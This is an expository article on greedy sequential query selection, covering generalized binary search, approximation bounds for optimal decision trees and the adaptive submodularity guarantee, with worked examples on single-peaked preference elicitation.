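# Adaptive submodularity and guarantees for greedy sequential query selection

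## The problem of choosing questions one at a time

Sequential query selection is the problem of identifying something unknown by asking questions one after another, where each question may depend on the earlier answers. *Performance Bounds on the Splitting Algorithm for Binary Testing* (Garey and Graham, 1974) lists machine fault-finding, medical diagnosis and species identification among its uses. Learning a person's preferences is another example. A program offers two options, records the person's choice, and then decides what to offer next. The learner, meaning the person or program asking the questions, tries to learn as much as it can from few questions, since each one takes time, money or patience.

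Most learners are greedy, or myopic. They ask the question that looks best for the next step alone, take in the answer, and choose again. A greedy learner can start badly because it never considers the second question while choosing the first. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition that provably limits the loss from choosing this way. The condition is a version of diminishing returns for questions chosen as the answers arrive, and it builds on older results about search and choosing sets of items.

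### Hypotheses, queries and policies

A *hypothesis* is one candidate for the unknown thing, such as a possible disease or favourite. The *prior* gives each hypothesis a probability before questioning starts. A *query* is a question or test whose answer depends on which hypothesis is true. If answers contain no errors, each one rules out every hypothesis that would have produced a different answer. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with all answers so far.

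A *policy* is a rule that uses the queries and answers so far to choose the next query or stop. One can draw it as a decision tree with the first query at the root. Each possible answer is a branch that leads to either the next query or a leaf, where questioning ends.

A person's ideal is one of eight options in a row, numbered 1 to 8, such as possible budget sizes. Each option is the ideal with probability 1/8. The learner may ask "i or i+1?" for any i from 1 to 7. If the person picks i, their ideal is at or below i, and if they pick i+1, it is above i.

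That inference assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that on either side of the ideal, the person prefers closer options. Without this assumption, the answer concerns only the two options compared. With it, someone whose ideal is 6 prefers 5 to 4, and would never answer "4" to "4 or 5?". Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, considered the assumption quite reasonable for numerical choices such as budgets but less so for elections, where candidates differ in more than one respect. Conitzer also knew of no empirical study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked.

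With single-peaked preferences and error-free answers, three questions always find the ideal:

```
4 or 5?
├── "4": 2 or 3?
│        ├── "2": 1 or 2?
│        └── "3": 3 or 4?
└── "5": 6 or 7?
         ├── "6": 5 or 6?
         └── "7": 7 or 8?
```

The version space shrinks from eight options to four, then two, and the option picked in the last answer is the ideal. A learner who started at the left end and worked right ("1 or 2?", "2 or 3?" and so on) would finish after one question if the ideal were 1, but would need seven if it were 7 or 8, with an average of about 4.4.

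### A budget of questions or a target to reach

The theorems treat two versions of the query selection problem separately. In both, a function f measures the value of the answers collected, for instance the total prior probability of the hypotheses they rule out. Under a *fixed budget*, the learner may ask at most k queries and tries to maximize the expected value of f. Under a *fixed target*, the learner must reach some value Q whichever hypothesis is true, and tries to minimize the expected number of queries.

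In the row of eight, the tree above rules out 3/4 of the probability with a budget of two questions. Opening with "1 or 2?" and then splitting the remaining options as evenly as possible would rule out only 0.59 on average. Full identification requires ruling out everything but the true ideal, a target of 7/8, which the tree reaches in three questions. No policy needs fewer questions on average, because a binary tree with eight leaves has an average depth of at least three.

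Some authors measure the longest path through the tree instead of the average one. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) names worst-case and average-case depth as the two most common measures of a tree's quality. In the row of eight, both depths are three, but a policy that is good by one measure can be poor by the other.

### Why learners settle for near-optimal

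In principle, a computer could find the best tree by working backwards, solving every small version space first and then using those solutions to solve larger ones. According to Garey and Graham, this method takes up to N·2^M operations for N tests and M hypotheses. That is only 1,792 operations for the row of eight, but about 7 × 10^19 for 60 tests and 60 hypotheses.

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that a cleverer method is unlikely to solve the general case efficiently. *Optimum Binary Search Trees on the Hierarchical Memory Model* (Thite, 2001) restates the task as building a tree of yes/no tests that identifies every object in a finite set with the smallest expected number of tests. This task is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved it in time growing only as a power of the problem's size would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a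 fast method. Hyafil and Rivest proved this by showing how to turn any instance of exact cover by 3-sets, a problem already known to be hard, into a question about an optimal tree. Exact cover by 3-sets asks whether some of a given collection of triples cover every object exactly once. The task therefore remains NP-hard even if each test only asks whether the object belongs to a particular group of three.

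This result does not apply to the row of eight, because all its questions cut the same line in two. Thite describes a fast algorithm by Hu and Tucker that finds the best tree for such ordered problems, even with unequal probabilities. The difficulty comes from tests that group the hypotheses in ways that cut across each other.

The term "decision tree" can mislead here, because in machine learning it usually means a classifier that sorts labelled examples, often into just two classes. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) presents the 1976 theorem as a result about trees that fit a dataset. Identification is the special case in which every item has its own label. Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, warned that writers had confused identification with the two-class problem, which is much harder to approximate.

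So the realistic aim is a *near-optimal* policy. Theorists describe how close a policy comes to optimal with an *approximation ratio*, which bounds how much worse its result can be than the best policy's. For example, the bound might guarantee at least 63% of the best possible value for a fixed budget, or at most three times the fewest possible queries for a fixed target.

A small example from Garey and Graham has four objects with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The learner can test whether the object is in {1, 2}, whether it is in {1, 4}, or whether it is object 4. The greedy learner first tests {1, 4}, which splits the probability exactly in half, and always needs two tests. The best policy first tests whether the object is 4. It needs one test for object 4, two for object 3 and three for objects 1 and 2, an average of 1.9. The greedy policy therefore needs about 1.05 times as many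 tests on average as the best policy.

A guarantee has to hold for every possible case, so it is usually much looser than that. Adler and Heeringa proved that if n items are equally likely, a greedy tree needs on average at most ln(n) + 1 times as many questions as the best tree. For eight items the factor is about 3.1, although the greedy tree is optimal in the row of eight.

### Diminishing returns for sets

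The theory of greedy guarantees began with the simpler task of choosing a set of items whose effects are all known in advance. In an example with six rooms and three sensors, sensor A covers rooms 2, 3, 4 and 5, sensor B covers rooms 1, 2 and 3, and sensor C covers rooms 4, 5 and 6. The value of a set of sensors is the number of rooms it covers. Sensor B adds three rooms on its own, but only room 1 if sensor A is already in the set.

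A set function f is *submodular* if this pattern holds throughout: an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for every set A inside a set B, and every item e outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

The function is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers its value. Covered rooms satisfy both conditions.

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that for a monotone submodular function that is worth nothing on the empty set, greedy selection of k items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value that any k items can achieve. Later proofs about questions imitate theirs. At each stage, the gap is the difference in value between the best set of k items and the greedy set. Adding all k of the best items to the greedy set would close the gap. By submodularity, the gains from adding each item separately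 sum to at least the gain from adding them all together, so at least one item would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that item. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

With two sensors, the same calculation guarantees at least 75% of the best possible coverage. Greedy selection takes A first and then B or C, and covers five rooms. B and C together would cover all six, so the greedy pair achieves 83%.

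Wolsey showed in 1982 that if f takes only whole-number values, the greedy rule reaches a fixed target with at most 1 + ln(m) times the smallest possible number of items, where m is the largest value of any single item. In the sensor example, m is 4 and the factor is about 2.4. The greedy rule uses three sensors to cover all six rooms, where two would do. Without the restriction to whole numbers, a step that gains very little can leave a tiny remainder that takes many more steps to clear. Wolsey also gave bounds for other functions, but they depend on finer details of the function or of the particular run, and algnotes, in *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization*, calls them not fully satisfying.

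### Why a set is not a policy

Both theorems are about choosing sets, so neither covers a learner who chooses each question based on earlier answers. Such a learner follows a policy, which is a tree of questions that branches on each answer. With seven possible yes-or-no questions, there are 35 sets of three, but 157,500 ways to fill in a three-level tree without repeating a question along any path.

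The definition of submodularity also stops making sense, because it compares what an item adds to a small set with what it adds to a larger one, and what a question adds depends on earlier answers. In the row of eight, asking "2 or 3?" after "4 or 5?" halves the version space if the person picked 4 but is useless if they picked 5. The proof has the same problem, because it adds the items of one best set to the greedy set, whereas the best policy asks different people different questions.

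Averaging over the possible answers gives a proper set function. Golovin and Krause point out that if f is submodular for each fixed hypothesis, its average is submodular too, so the 1978 theorem applies to a questionnaire written in advance. But the guarantee is then only relative to the best such questionnaire. In the row of eight, the best three fixed questions are "2 or 3?", "4 or 5?" and "6 or 7?". They leave two candidates, ruling out 3/4 of the probability, while the tree rules out 7/8. A guarantee for trees needs a notion of diminishing returns that takes the answers into account, and adaptive submodularity provides one.

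### Noisy answers and information

Real people make mistakes, most of all between options they like almost equally. The standard description is the *logistic* model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each option a utility u, a number for how much the person likes it, and sets the probability that the person picks a over b at

1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

Equal utilities give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and the probability approaches certainty as the difference grows.

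Suppose that in the row of eight, utility falls by 1 with every step away from the ideal. Neighbouring options then always differ by 1, so each answer is right with probability 0.73. If errors are independent, all three answers in the tree are right only 39% of the time. After the answer "4" to "4 or 5?", options 1 to 4 each have a probability of about 18%, and options 5 to 8 each have about 7%. No answer rules out any option, so the version space still contains all eight, and a learner that counts eliminated hypotheses would record no progress.

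*Shannon entropy* measures the remaining uncertainty, even when answers can be wrong. It is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all hypotheses, in bits, where p is each hypothesis's probability. Eight equally likely options have an entropy of 3 bits, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The *information gain* of a query is the expected fall in entropy once it is answered. Without errors, "4 or 5?" has a gain of exactly 1 bit, and the lopsided "1 or 2?" has a gain of 0.54. If answers are right only 73% of the time, the gain from "4 or 5?" falls to 0.16.

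Information gain also explains why the greedy learner lost in the four-object case. Its first test gained 1 bit, compared with 0.97 for the better first test, but its second gained only 0.85 bits on average because the remaining pairs had unequal probabilities. After the better first test, the learner either is finished or has three objects left, which the next test splits into two groups of equal probability, gaining a full bit. Garey and Graham gave this as the general reason that greedy testing can fail. An informative first test may leave groups that the remaining tests split badly.

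## Generalized binary search with error-free answers, 1974–2019

Generalized binary search (GBS) is the greedy policy for error-free answers. For every available query, it adds up the probability of the hypotheses consistent with each possible answer, then selects the query that splits the probability most evenly among the answers. It drops every hypothesis that the answer contradicts and repeats until one remains. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, trace the rule to Garey and Graham, who called it the splitting algorithm.

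### A run on five options

Suppose that five options stand in a row and preferences are single-peaked. Option 1 is the ideal with probability 0.40, and options 2 to 5 with probability 0.15 each. The learner has four questions:

| Question | Probability of each answer | Expected probability removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2?" | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.97 |
| "2 or 3?" | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
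| "3 or 4?" | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.88 |
| "4 or 5?" | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.61 |

GBS opens with "2 or 3?". The best tree opens with "1 or 2?":

In one example of generalized binary search (GBS), the first query is a choice between 2 and 3. If the answer is 2, the next query is between 1 and 2. If the answer is 3, the next query is between 3 and 4. A second answer of 3 identifies 3 as the ideal, while an answer of 4 leads to a query between 4 and 5.

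Best tree
1 or 2?
├── "1": the ideal is 1
└── "2": 3 or 4?
         ├── "3": 2 or 3?
         └── "4": 4 or 5?
```

GBS needs two questions for options 1, 2 and 3 and three for options 4 and 5, an average of 2.3. The best tree needs one question for option 1 and three for each of the others, an average of 2.2. GBS does worse because its first split, though more even, can leave three equally likely options, which no question can divide in half.

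The last two columns of the table rank the questions in the same order, as they always do when each question has two possible answers and the answers are error-free. The information gain of a query equals the entropy of its answer minus the entropy that the answer would still have if the learner knew the true hypothesis. Without errors the second term is zero, so the gain depends only on q, the probability of one of the two answers, and grows as q approaches 1/2. The expected probability removed, 2q(1 − q), also grows as q approaches 1/2. GBS and greedy information gain therefore pick the same query, apart from ties.

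When a query has more than two possible answers, the rules can disagree. A query with answer probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gains 1.36 bits, while an even two-way split gains only 1 bit. But the even split removes 0.50 of the probability on average, and the four-way query removes 0.48. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (Li, Liang and Mussmann, 2019) uses a third rule, which minimizes the probability left after the least helpful answer.

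### Guarantees for any prior

Garey and Graham showed in 1974 that even with equally likely hypotheses, the greedy tree's expected cost can exceed any fixed multiple of the best tree's. In 1999, S. Rao Kosaraju, Teresa Przytycka and Ryan Borgstrom proved the first upper bound for the general yes-or-no problem, showing that a greedy method stays within a factor of order log n of the best tree for n hypotheses.

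In 2004 Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, arrived at the same rule from machine learning. The learner has many unlabelled examples and must identify the classifier that fits them all, using as few labels as possible. If the examples lie on a line and the classifier is a cut-off point, binary search finds it with about log₂(m) labels for m examples. If they lie on a circle and the classifier is a straight line through the plane, some classifiers take all m labels to identify. For some other classes, every policy needs at least m/8 labels on average. A useful guarantee therefore has to compare GBS with the best tree for the same problem.

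Dasgupta's theorem does this. If the best tree needs Q* questions on average, GBS needs at most

4 · Q* · ln(1/p_min),

where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For the five options the factor is 7.6, although GBS actually asks only 1.05 times as many questions as the best tree.

The proof rests on the expected probability that a query removes. If a query splits a version space of probability w into parts a and b, it removes 2ab/w on average. This amount never rises as the version space shrinks. Information gain lacks that property, so Dasgupta could not use it. In the row of five, "3 or 4?" gains 0.88 bits at the start and a full bit after the answer "2" to "1 or 2?", but the probability it removes falls from 0.42 to 0.30. (Golovin and Krause later built a second proof on this property, through adaptive submodularity.)

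The next step is to show that a short tree must contain a good query. Two hypotheses drawn independently from the prior differ with probability 1 − c, where c is the sum of the squared prior probabilities. Any complete tree separates two different hypotheses at exactly one node. A node that splits probability w into a and b separates the two draws with probability 2ab, which is w times the amount its query removes. If no query removes more than Δ, then 1 − c is at most Δ times the sum of w over all nodes. That sum is the tree's expected number of questions, because each hypothesis contributes its probability once at every node on its path. So Q* is at least (1 − c)/Δ, and some query must remove at least (1 − c)/Q*. In the row of five, c is 0.25 and Q* is 2.2, so some question must remove at least 0.34, and GBS found one that removes 0.495.

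As long as c is at most 1/2 within the current version space, each greedy question removes on average at least a fraction 1/(2Q) of the version space's remaining probability, where Q is the average number of questions the best tree needs for the remaining hypotheses. Q can exceed Q* in some branches, but its probability-weighted average across branches does not. The bound contains a logarithm because the remaining probability can shrink from 1 to p_min before questioning ends. The hard case is when one hypothesis is more probable than all the others combined, because GBS may then remove very little probability for many steps. Dasgupta handles this case separately by comparing the number of questions GBS takes to confirm or reject that hypothesis with the number the best tree takes to reach it.

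### Very small probabilities

Dasgupta also showed that the dependence on p_min is unavoidable for GBS. For any m, there is a problem with 2m + 1 hypotheses in which the best tree needs fewer than three questions on average, while GBS needs at least m/2.

In a construction with m = 100, one hypothesis, h, has probability 1/2, and the others form 100 pairs, each with one red and one blue member. The first pair has a total probability of 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on, with the last two pairs equal so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The learner may ask "is it in pair i?" for any i, "is it red?" or "is it blue?". Two answers of "no" to the colour questions identify h, and a tree that starts with them needs about 2.75 questions on average. But at each step, the question about the next pair splits the probability exactly as evenly as a colour question. If generalized binary search (GBS) always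 breaks these ties in favour of the pair question, it goes through the pairs one by one, asks 100 questions whenever h is true, and averages 51.5 questions. Shifting a little probability towards the earlier pairs would make GBS choose the same questions without any ties.

Kosaraju and colleagues had already found a remedy: run the greedy rule on a modified prior. Guillory and Bilmes (2009) work out the details in *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs*. If all questions cost the same, the learner adds 1/n³ to every hypothesis whose probability is below 1/n³ and subtracts the total from one hypothesis whose probability is at least 1/n. The smallest probability is then at least 1/n³, so ln(1/p_min) is at most 3 ln(n). A tree without useless questions asks at most n questions for any hypothesis, so modifying the prior changes its expected cost by at most half in either direction. The greedy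 tree for the modified prior is therefore within a factor of order log n of the best tree for the original one. In the problem with 100 pairs, 80 pairs receive extra probability. "Is it red?" then removes slightly more than any question about a pair, so the greedy rule finds the short tree.

Guillory and Bilmes also allowed queries with different costs and any number of answers. Their rule picks the query that removes the most expected probability per unit of cost. Its expected cost is at most 12 · ln(1/p_min) times the lowest possible, a factor that does not depend on the query costs. Choosing a query that achieves only a fraction 1 − ε of the maximum multiplies this factor by just 1/(1 − ε), which helps when there are too many queries to check. Modifying the prior removes p_min here too, but the new factor, 108 · ln(n · c_max/c_min), depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest cost.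 A very unlikely hypothesis may take very expensive queries to identify, so even a small increase in its probability can distort the expected cost. Guillory and Bilmes left open whether any algorithm could have a factor that depends on neither p_min nor the cost ratio. Golovin and Krause report that Gupta and colleagues found one in 2010, but it is more complex than the greedy rule.

### How much better could any algorithm do?

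For general priors, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve the order of these bounds unless P = NP. Chakaravarthy and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a factor of smaller order than log n is NP-hard, by a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering all elements with as few of the given sets as possible. The link is clearest when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability. The expected number of questions is then almost entirely the number asked to separate that hypothesis from the rest, and each question covers the hypotheses it would rule out.

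This argument fails when the priors are equal, because no hypothesis can dominate, but GBS can still do badly. For n equally likely hypotheses, where n is any power of two from 16 up, Dasgupta gives a problem that the best tree solves with order log n questions, while GBS needs more by a factor of order log n / log log n. The hypotheses in such problems can form dense clusters, each easy to search once the learner has found it. The best tree uses its first questions to find the right cluster, whereas GBS selects other questions that shrink the version space faster at first.

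These results left a gap for equal priors. GBS was guaranteed to be within a factor of order log n of optimal, but the worst known example had a ratio of only order log n / log log n. Kosaraju and colleagues had conjectured in 1999 that this smaller factor was the true worst case. The best hardness result was much weaker, as Chakaravarthy and colleagues had shown only that approximation within a factor below 4 is NP-hard.

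### Equal priors: harder problems, better ratios

Li and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2019. For yes-or-no questions and equal priors, GBS needs at most

6 · log(n) / log(C_OPT)

times the best expected number of questions, C_OPT. Since C_OPT is at least log₂(n), the factor is never of larger order than log n / log log n. If C_OPT is as large as the square root of n, the factor is at most 12, however many hypotheses there are.

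The proof sums the probabilities of all nodes in the greedy tree, which again gives the expected number of questions, and treats two kinds of node separately. At a *balanced* node, the less likely answer has at least a fraction 1/(2·C_OPT) of the node's probability, so each visit yields a minimum amount of information. Identifying one of n equally likely hypotheses takes log₂(n) bits in total, which limits how often the learner can visit balanced nodes. These nodes contribute at most 2 · C_OPT · log(n)/log(2·C_OPT) to the expected number of questions.

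At an *unbalanced* node, the less likely answer covers only a small part of what remains. Formally, for some whole number s, the node has probability above 2/C_OPT^s and its smaller branch has probability at most 1/C_OPT^s. For each s, such nodes form chains in which the learner keeps receiving the likelier answer and removes a few hypotheses at a time. Along a chain, GBS is in effect greedily solving *min-sum set cover*, the problem of choosing an order that covers the hypotheses as early as possible on average. Feige, Lovász and Tetali had proved that the greedy order is within a factor of 4 of the best. The optimal tree must cover the same hypotheses too, so the chains for each s together add at most 4·C_OPT to GBS's expected number of queries.

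GBS has a better ratio on harder problems because s has fewer possible values. These scales are 1/C_OPT, 1/C_OPT², and so on down to 1/n, so there are only log(n)/log(C_OPT) of them, and the number falls as C_OPT grows. GBS may lose a factor of 4 at every scale, so fewer scales mean less total loss. GBS also never asks more than n − 1 questions, so the larger C_OPT is, the smaller the factor by which GBS can exceed it.

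The bound is tight up to a constant factor. For any target value of C_OPT between log n and n, Li and colleagues construct a problem whose C_OPT is at most eight times the target and on which GBS asks more questions on average than the best tree, by a factor of order log n / log C_OPT. For problems of ordinary size, however, Adler and Heeringa's older factor of ln(n) + 1 is often smaller. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the older factor is 14.8, and the new one is smaller only if the best tree needs more than about 270 questions on average. If the best tree needs 20, the new factor is 27.7.

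If the priors are unequal, the bound gains a term, ln(p_max/p_min), where p_max is the largest prior probability. Li and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can avoid a term of this order when the ratio grows as a power of n, unless P = NP.

Their result also suggests that equal priors make the problem easier for algorithms in general. GBS does well when C_OPT is large. When C_OPT is small, a computer can search all shallow trees exhaustively, keep the best one, and repeat the process on the hypotheses it leaves unseparated. Combining the two methods gets within a factor of about 18 of the best tree in time roughly 2^√n, and shorter running times give larger constant factors. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take fully exponential time, then achieving any given factor that grows with n is not NP-hard.

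### When GBS needs only order log n questions

An approximation ratio only compares GBS with the best decision tree, which may also need many questions. For some families of problems, however, GBS identifies the correct hypothesis in order log n questions even in the worst case, and no policy that asks yes-or-no questions has a better order of growth.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, gives two conditions that together are enough. The first is that the problem is *k-neighborly*: the learner can get from any query to any other through a series of queries in which consecutive ones differ in their answers for at most k hypotheses. The second concerns a *coherence parameter* c*, which is near 0 if there is some way of drawing queries at random so that every hypothesis answers "yes" about half the time. GBS then identifies any of N hypotheses with at most

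⌈log(N) / log(1/λ)⌉ queries, where λ is the larger of (1 + c*)/2 and (k + 1)/(k + 2).

The coherence condition ensures that if no query splits the version space well, there is one query to which most hypotheses answer "yes" and another to which most answer "no". The majority answer must switch somewhere on the path between these two queries. If each step on the path changes the answers of at most k hypotheses, some query along it must split the version space well unless few hypotheses remain.

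In the row of eight, the answers to neighbouring questions differ for only one option. For example, "3 or 4?" and "4 or 5?" differ only for option 4. So k is 1. Adding a question with a known answer at each end makes c* equal to 0. Nowak's bound is then six questions, twice the three that GBS needs.

Many discrete problems fail the first condition. Mussmann and Liang studied four, including the search for a logical formula and the location of an object on a grid, in which k is at least √n/2 and the bound is almost useless. Their weaker condition, *split-neighborly*, allows consecutive queries to differ on many hypotheses, as long as each group of those hypotheses has some further query that divides it reasonably well. With a suitable coherence parameter, this condition still guarantees order log n questions.

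One of their examples resembles Dasgupta's circle. The data points are the corners of a convex polygon, and a straight line separates the positive corners from the negative ones. If every candidate line leaves at least a quarter of the corners on each side, GBS needs at most 3.2 · log₂(n) labels. Without that restriction, the candidates include lines that cut off a single corner, and the learner may have to check every corner to find that corner.

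All of this assumes error-free answers. A single error can make GBS discard the truth for good.

### Improvements since 2019

Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, proved an approximation factor of 8 · (1 + ln n) for a greedy rule that handles any prior, any costs and any number of answers. The rule picks the query that eliminates the largest expected *number* of hypotheses per unit of cost, whereas GBS uses their probability. An earlier greedy rule from 2020 had a factor of the right order, but they estimate that its constant was over 100. Proofs through adaptive submodularity have reached smaller constants in special cases, but for general priors their factor still depends on p_min.

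Counting hypotheses avoids the problem with the 100 pairs without changing the prior. At the start, "is it in pair 1?" eliminates about 51 of the 201 hypotheses on average, and "is it red?" eliminates about 100, so the new rule asks both colour questions first. The rule is still greedy, though, and in the row of five it first asks "2 or 3?", just as GBS does.

*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* instead chooses tests in groups. The algorithm finds a low-cost group whose combined answers would split the hypotheses into sufficiently small sets, runs tests from it until the version space is small enough, and then repeats. Any good tree must include such a group at some point, so each round's cost is at most a constant times the optimum, and order log n rounds suffice. With equal priors, the tree is simultaneously within a factor of 3.65 · log₂(n) of the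 best worst-case cost and 7.3 · log₂(n) of the best average cost. The second factor is about 10.5 · ln(n), well above Adler and Heeringa's for yes-or-no questions, so the advantages are a simpler proof and a single tree that covers both measures.

The October 2026 revision of the same paper lists one version of the problem for which the best achievable factor is still unknown. This version considers average cost and assumes equal priors, equal query costs and a fixed number of possible answers. Its hardness bound is still 4, and the guarantee for GBS is still of order log n / log log n.

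## Adaptive submodularity and the guarantee for a fixed number of questions, 2010–2011

Dasgupta's proof for GBS relies on the fact that the average probability a question removes never rises as the version space shrinks. In 2010 Golovin and Krause generalized this fact into a condition called adaptive submodularity. If an objective meets this condition and no query is expected to lower the objective, then with a fixed budget of k queries, the greedy policy achieves on average more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value that the best k-query policy achieves. The guarantee holds for any such objective, whether the learner is identifying a disease or placing sensors.

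### Gains that depend on earlier answers

A *realization*, φ, lists the answer that each available query would receive. In the row of eight, each possible ideal determines one realization. Someone whose ideal is 3 would answer "2" to "1 or 2?", "3" to "2 or 3?", "3" to "3 or 4?", and so on. A *partial realization*, ψ, lists only the queries asked so far and their answers. After one question, ψ might consist of "4 or 5?" and the answer "4". The objective f(S, φ) is the value of having asked the set of queries S when φ is the true realization.

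The *conditional expected gain* of a query e is the amount it would add to f on average, given the answers so far:

Δ(e | ψ) = E[ f(S ∪ {e}, Φ) − f(S, Φ) | Φ agrees with ψ ]

Here S is the set of queries in ψ, and Φ is the unknown true realization, drawn from the prior. The greedy policy always selects the query with the largest Δ(e | ψ).

An objective is *adaptive monotone* if no query ever has a negative expected gain. It is *adaptive submodular* if, whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ and possibly more answers,

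Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

for every query e that is not yet in ψ′. The inequality must hold for every possible set of extra answers. If a query's gain falls after most answers but rises after one rare answer, the objective fails the condition.

In the row of eight, let f be the prior probability of the options ruled out. At the start, "2 or 3?" removes 6/8 of the probability if the answer is "2", which happens a quarter of the time, and 2/8 otherwise, so its expected gain in f is 0.375. If the learner first asks "4 or 5?" and hears "4", options 1 to 4 remain, with a total probability of 0.5. Either answer to "2 or 3?" now removes half of that, so the gain is 0.25. If the first answer was "5", the answer to "2 or 3?" is already certain, so the gain is 0.

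The same holds for any error-free yes-or-no question. A question that splits the version space into parts of probability a and b removes an average probability of 2ab/(a + b), the harmonic mean of a and b. Further answers can only shrink the two parts, and a harmonic mean never rises when one of its terms falls. Golovin and Krause proved the same for questions with any number of answers. Information gain lacks this property, so the guarantee applies only to removed probability, even though the greedy learner chooses the same error-free yes-or-no questions under either measure.

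The 2010 paper first stated the condition for whole policy trees. Roughly, a question must contribute at least as much on average when a policy asks it earlier, for example third instead of tenth. Golovin and Krause proved that this is equivalent to the query-by-query inequality, which is much easier to check and became the definition in their 2011 journal article.

### The prior is part of the condition

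Adaptive submodularity depends on the prior as well as on f. Suppose that each query reveals one coin, and f counts the heads revealed. If the coins are fair and independent, each new coin adds 1/2 in expectation whatever the others showed, so f is adaptive submodular. Golovin and Krause change only the prior, so that with probability 1/2 all the coins show heads, and otherwise all show tails. The first coin still adds 1/2 in expectation, but if it shows heads, every other coin adds 1. Because the expected gain can rise in this way, f is no longer adaptive submodular, even though it is still a plain sum for any fixed realization.

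Something similar can happen when a learner counts the hypotheses it eliminates and ignores their probabilities. With equal priors, the count is proportional to the probability removed, so the condition holds. The condition fails in the row of five, where option 1 has probability 0.40 and the others 0.15 each. The question "4 or 5?" eliminates 1.45 options on average at the start, but 1.5 after the answer "2" to "1 or 2?". The probability it eliminates on average falls from 0.255 to 0.225.

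If the answers to different queries are independent, and f is a monotone submodular function of the query–answer pairs collected, then f is adaptive submodular. This covers the placement of sensors that may fail independently, where the learner sees whether each one works before placing the next. In identification, the answers all concern a single hidden hypothesis and are usually far from independent, so adaptive submodularity needed a separate proof.

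Adaptive submodularity can also depend on what the learner observes. In a marketing problem, a company gives a product to one person at a time, and each recipient may persuade friends to adopt it. Golovin and Krause claimed in their 2010 paper that the number of adopters is adaptive submodular even if the company sees only whether each recipient persuaded their direct contacts. They later retracted the claim and gave a counterexample with three people. Ann always persuades Bob, and Bob persuades Cat with probability 0.99. Once Ann has the product, the expected gain from giving one to Cat is only 0.01, because Cat will almost certainly adopt it anyway. But if the company also gives one to Bob and sees that he failed to persuade Cat, the gain from giving one to Cat rises to 1. Adaptive submodularity does hold if the company sees the whole chain of persuasion that each gift sets off.

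### Why greedy queries achieve 63%

The proof follows the 1978 argument for sets with one change. A hypothetical run of the whole best policy after the greedy queries replaces the step of adding the best set's items to the greedy set.

Let OPT be the expected value of the best policy with k queries, and let G_i be the expected value after i greedy queries. Imagine a learner who asks i greedy queries, then sets the answers aside and runs the best policy from its first question. Nobody would do this in practice, but its value gives a chain of inequalities:

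```
OPT ≤ value of i greedy queries, then the best policy

(adaptive monotonicity)
    ≤ G_i + k · E[largest single gain after i greedy queries]

(ADAPTIVE SUBMODULARITY)
    = G_i + k · (G_(i+1) − G_i)         (greedy choice)
```

The first line holds because the order of the queries does not affect the final value. The combined run includes every query the best policy would make, plus the greedy queries, and extra queries never lower the expected value.

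Only the second line uses adaptive submodularity. Suppose that the greedy queries have produced the answers ψ. When the best policy reaches one of its queries, e, the learner has all the answers in ψ and perhaps some more. The expected gain of e at that point is therefore at most Δ(e | ψ), its gain if asked straight after ψ, which is at most the largest gain of any single query after ψ. A query that the greedy policy has already asked adds nothing. Since the best policy asks at most k queries, together they add at most k times the largest single gain. This holds even though the best policy asks different people different questions.

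The last line holds because the greedy policy's next query has exactly that largest gain. Rearranging the chain gives

G_(i+1) − G_i ≥ (OPT − G_i) / k,

so every greedy query closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k queries at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

Without adaptive submodularity, the second line can fail badly. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in any of 100 boxes. One query reveals which box holds it, and every other query opens a box. The best two-query policy always gets the prize, but no first query gains more than 0.01, so the second line would wrongly limit the value of two queries to 0.02.

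No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction larger than 63% for general objectives unless P = NP. Uriel Feige proved this in 1998 even for sets, the special case in which every query has only one possible answer.

The guarantee is also modest in small problems. With three questions in the row of eight, it is 1 − (1 − 1/3)³, or about 70%, of the best value of 7/8, which comes to about 0.62. A learner who removed only that much would have about three candidates left on average, whereas the greedy learner identifies the ideal.

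### When the learner cannot find the best query

There may be too many queries to check, or the gains may be hard to compute. Suppose that each chosen query has at least 1/α of the largest available gain, for some α ≥ 1. Each step then closes at least 1/(αk) of the gap, and Golovin and Krause show that after ℓ such queries the learner has more than

1 − e^(−ℓ/(αk))

of the value of the best k-query policy. With α = 2 and equal budgets, this is 39%. Extra questions make up for poor choices: a learner who always finds at least half of the largest gain, but asks twice as many questions as the best policy, is back at 63%. An exact greedy learner with twice the budget reaches 86%.

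If each chosen query's gain is within a fixed amount ε of the largest, rather than within a fraction of it, the learner loses at most ℓε on top of the usual loss. This version suits learners that estimate gains by sampling hypotheses that fit the answers so far, because enough samples make the absolute error small with high probability.

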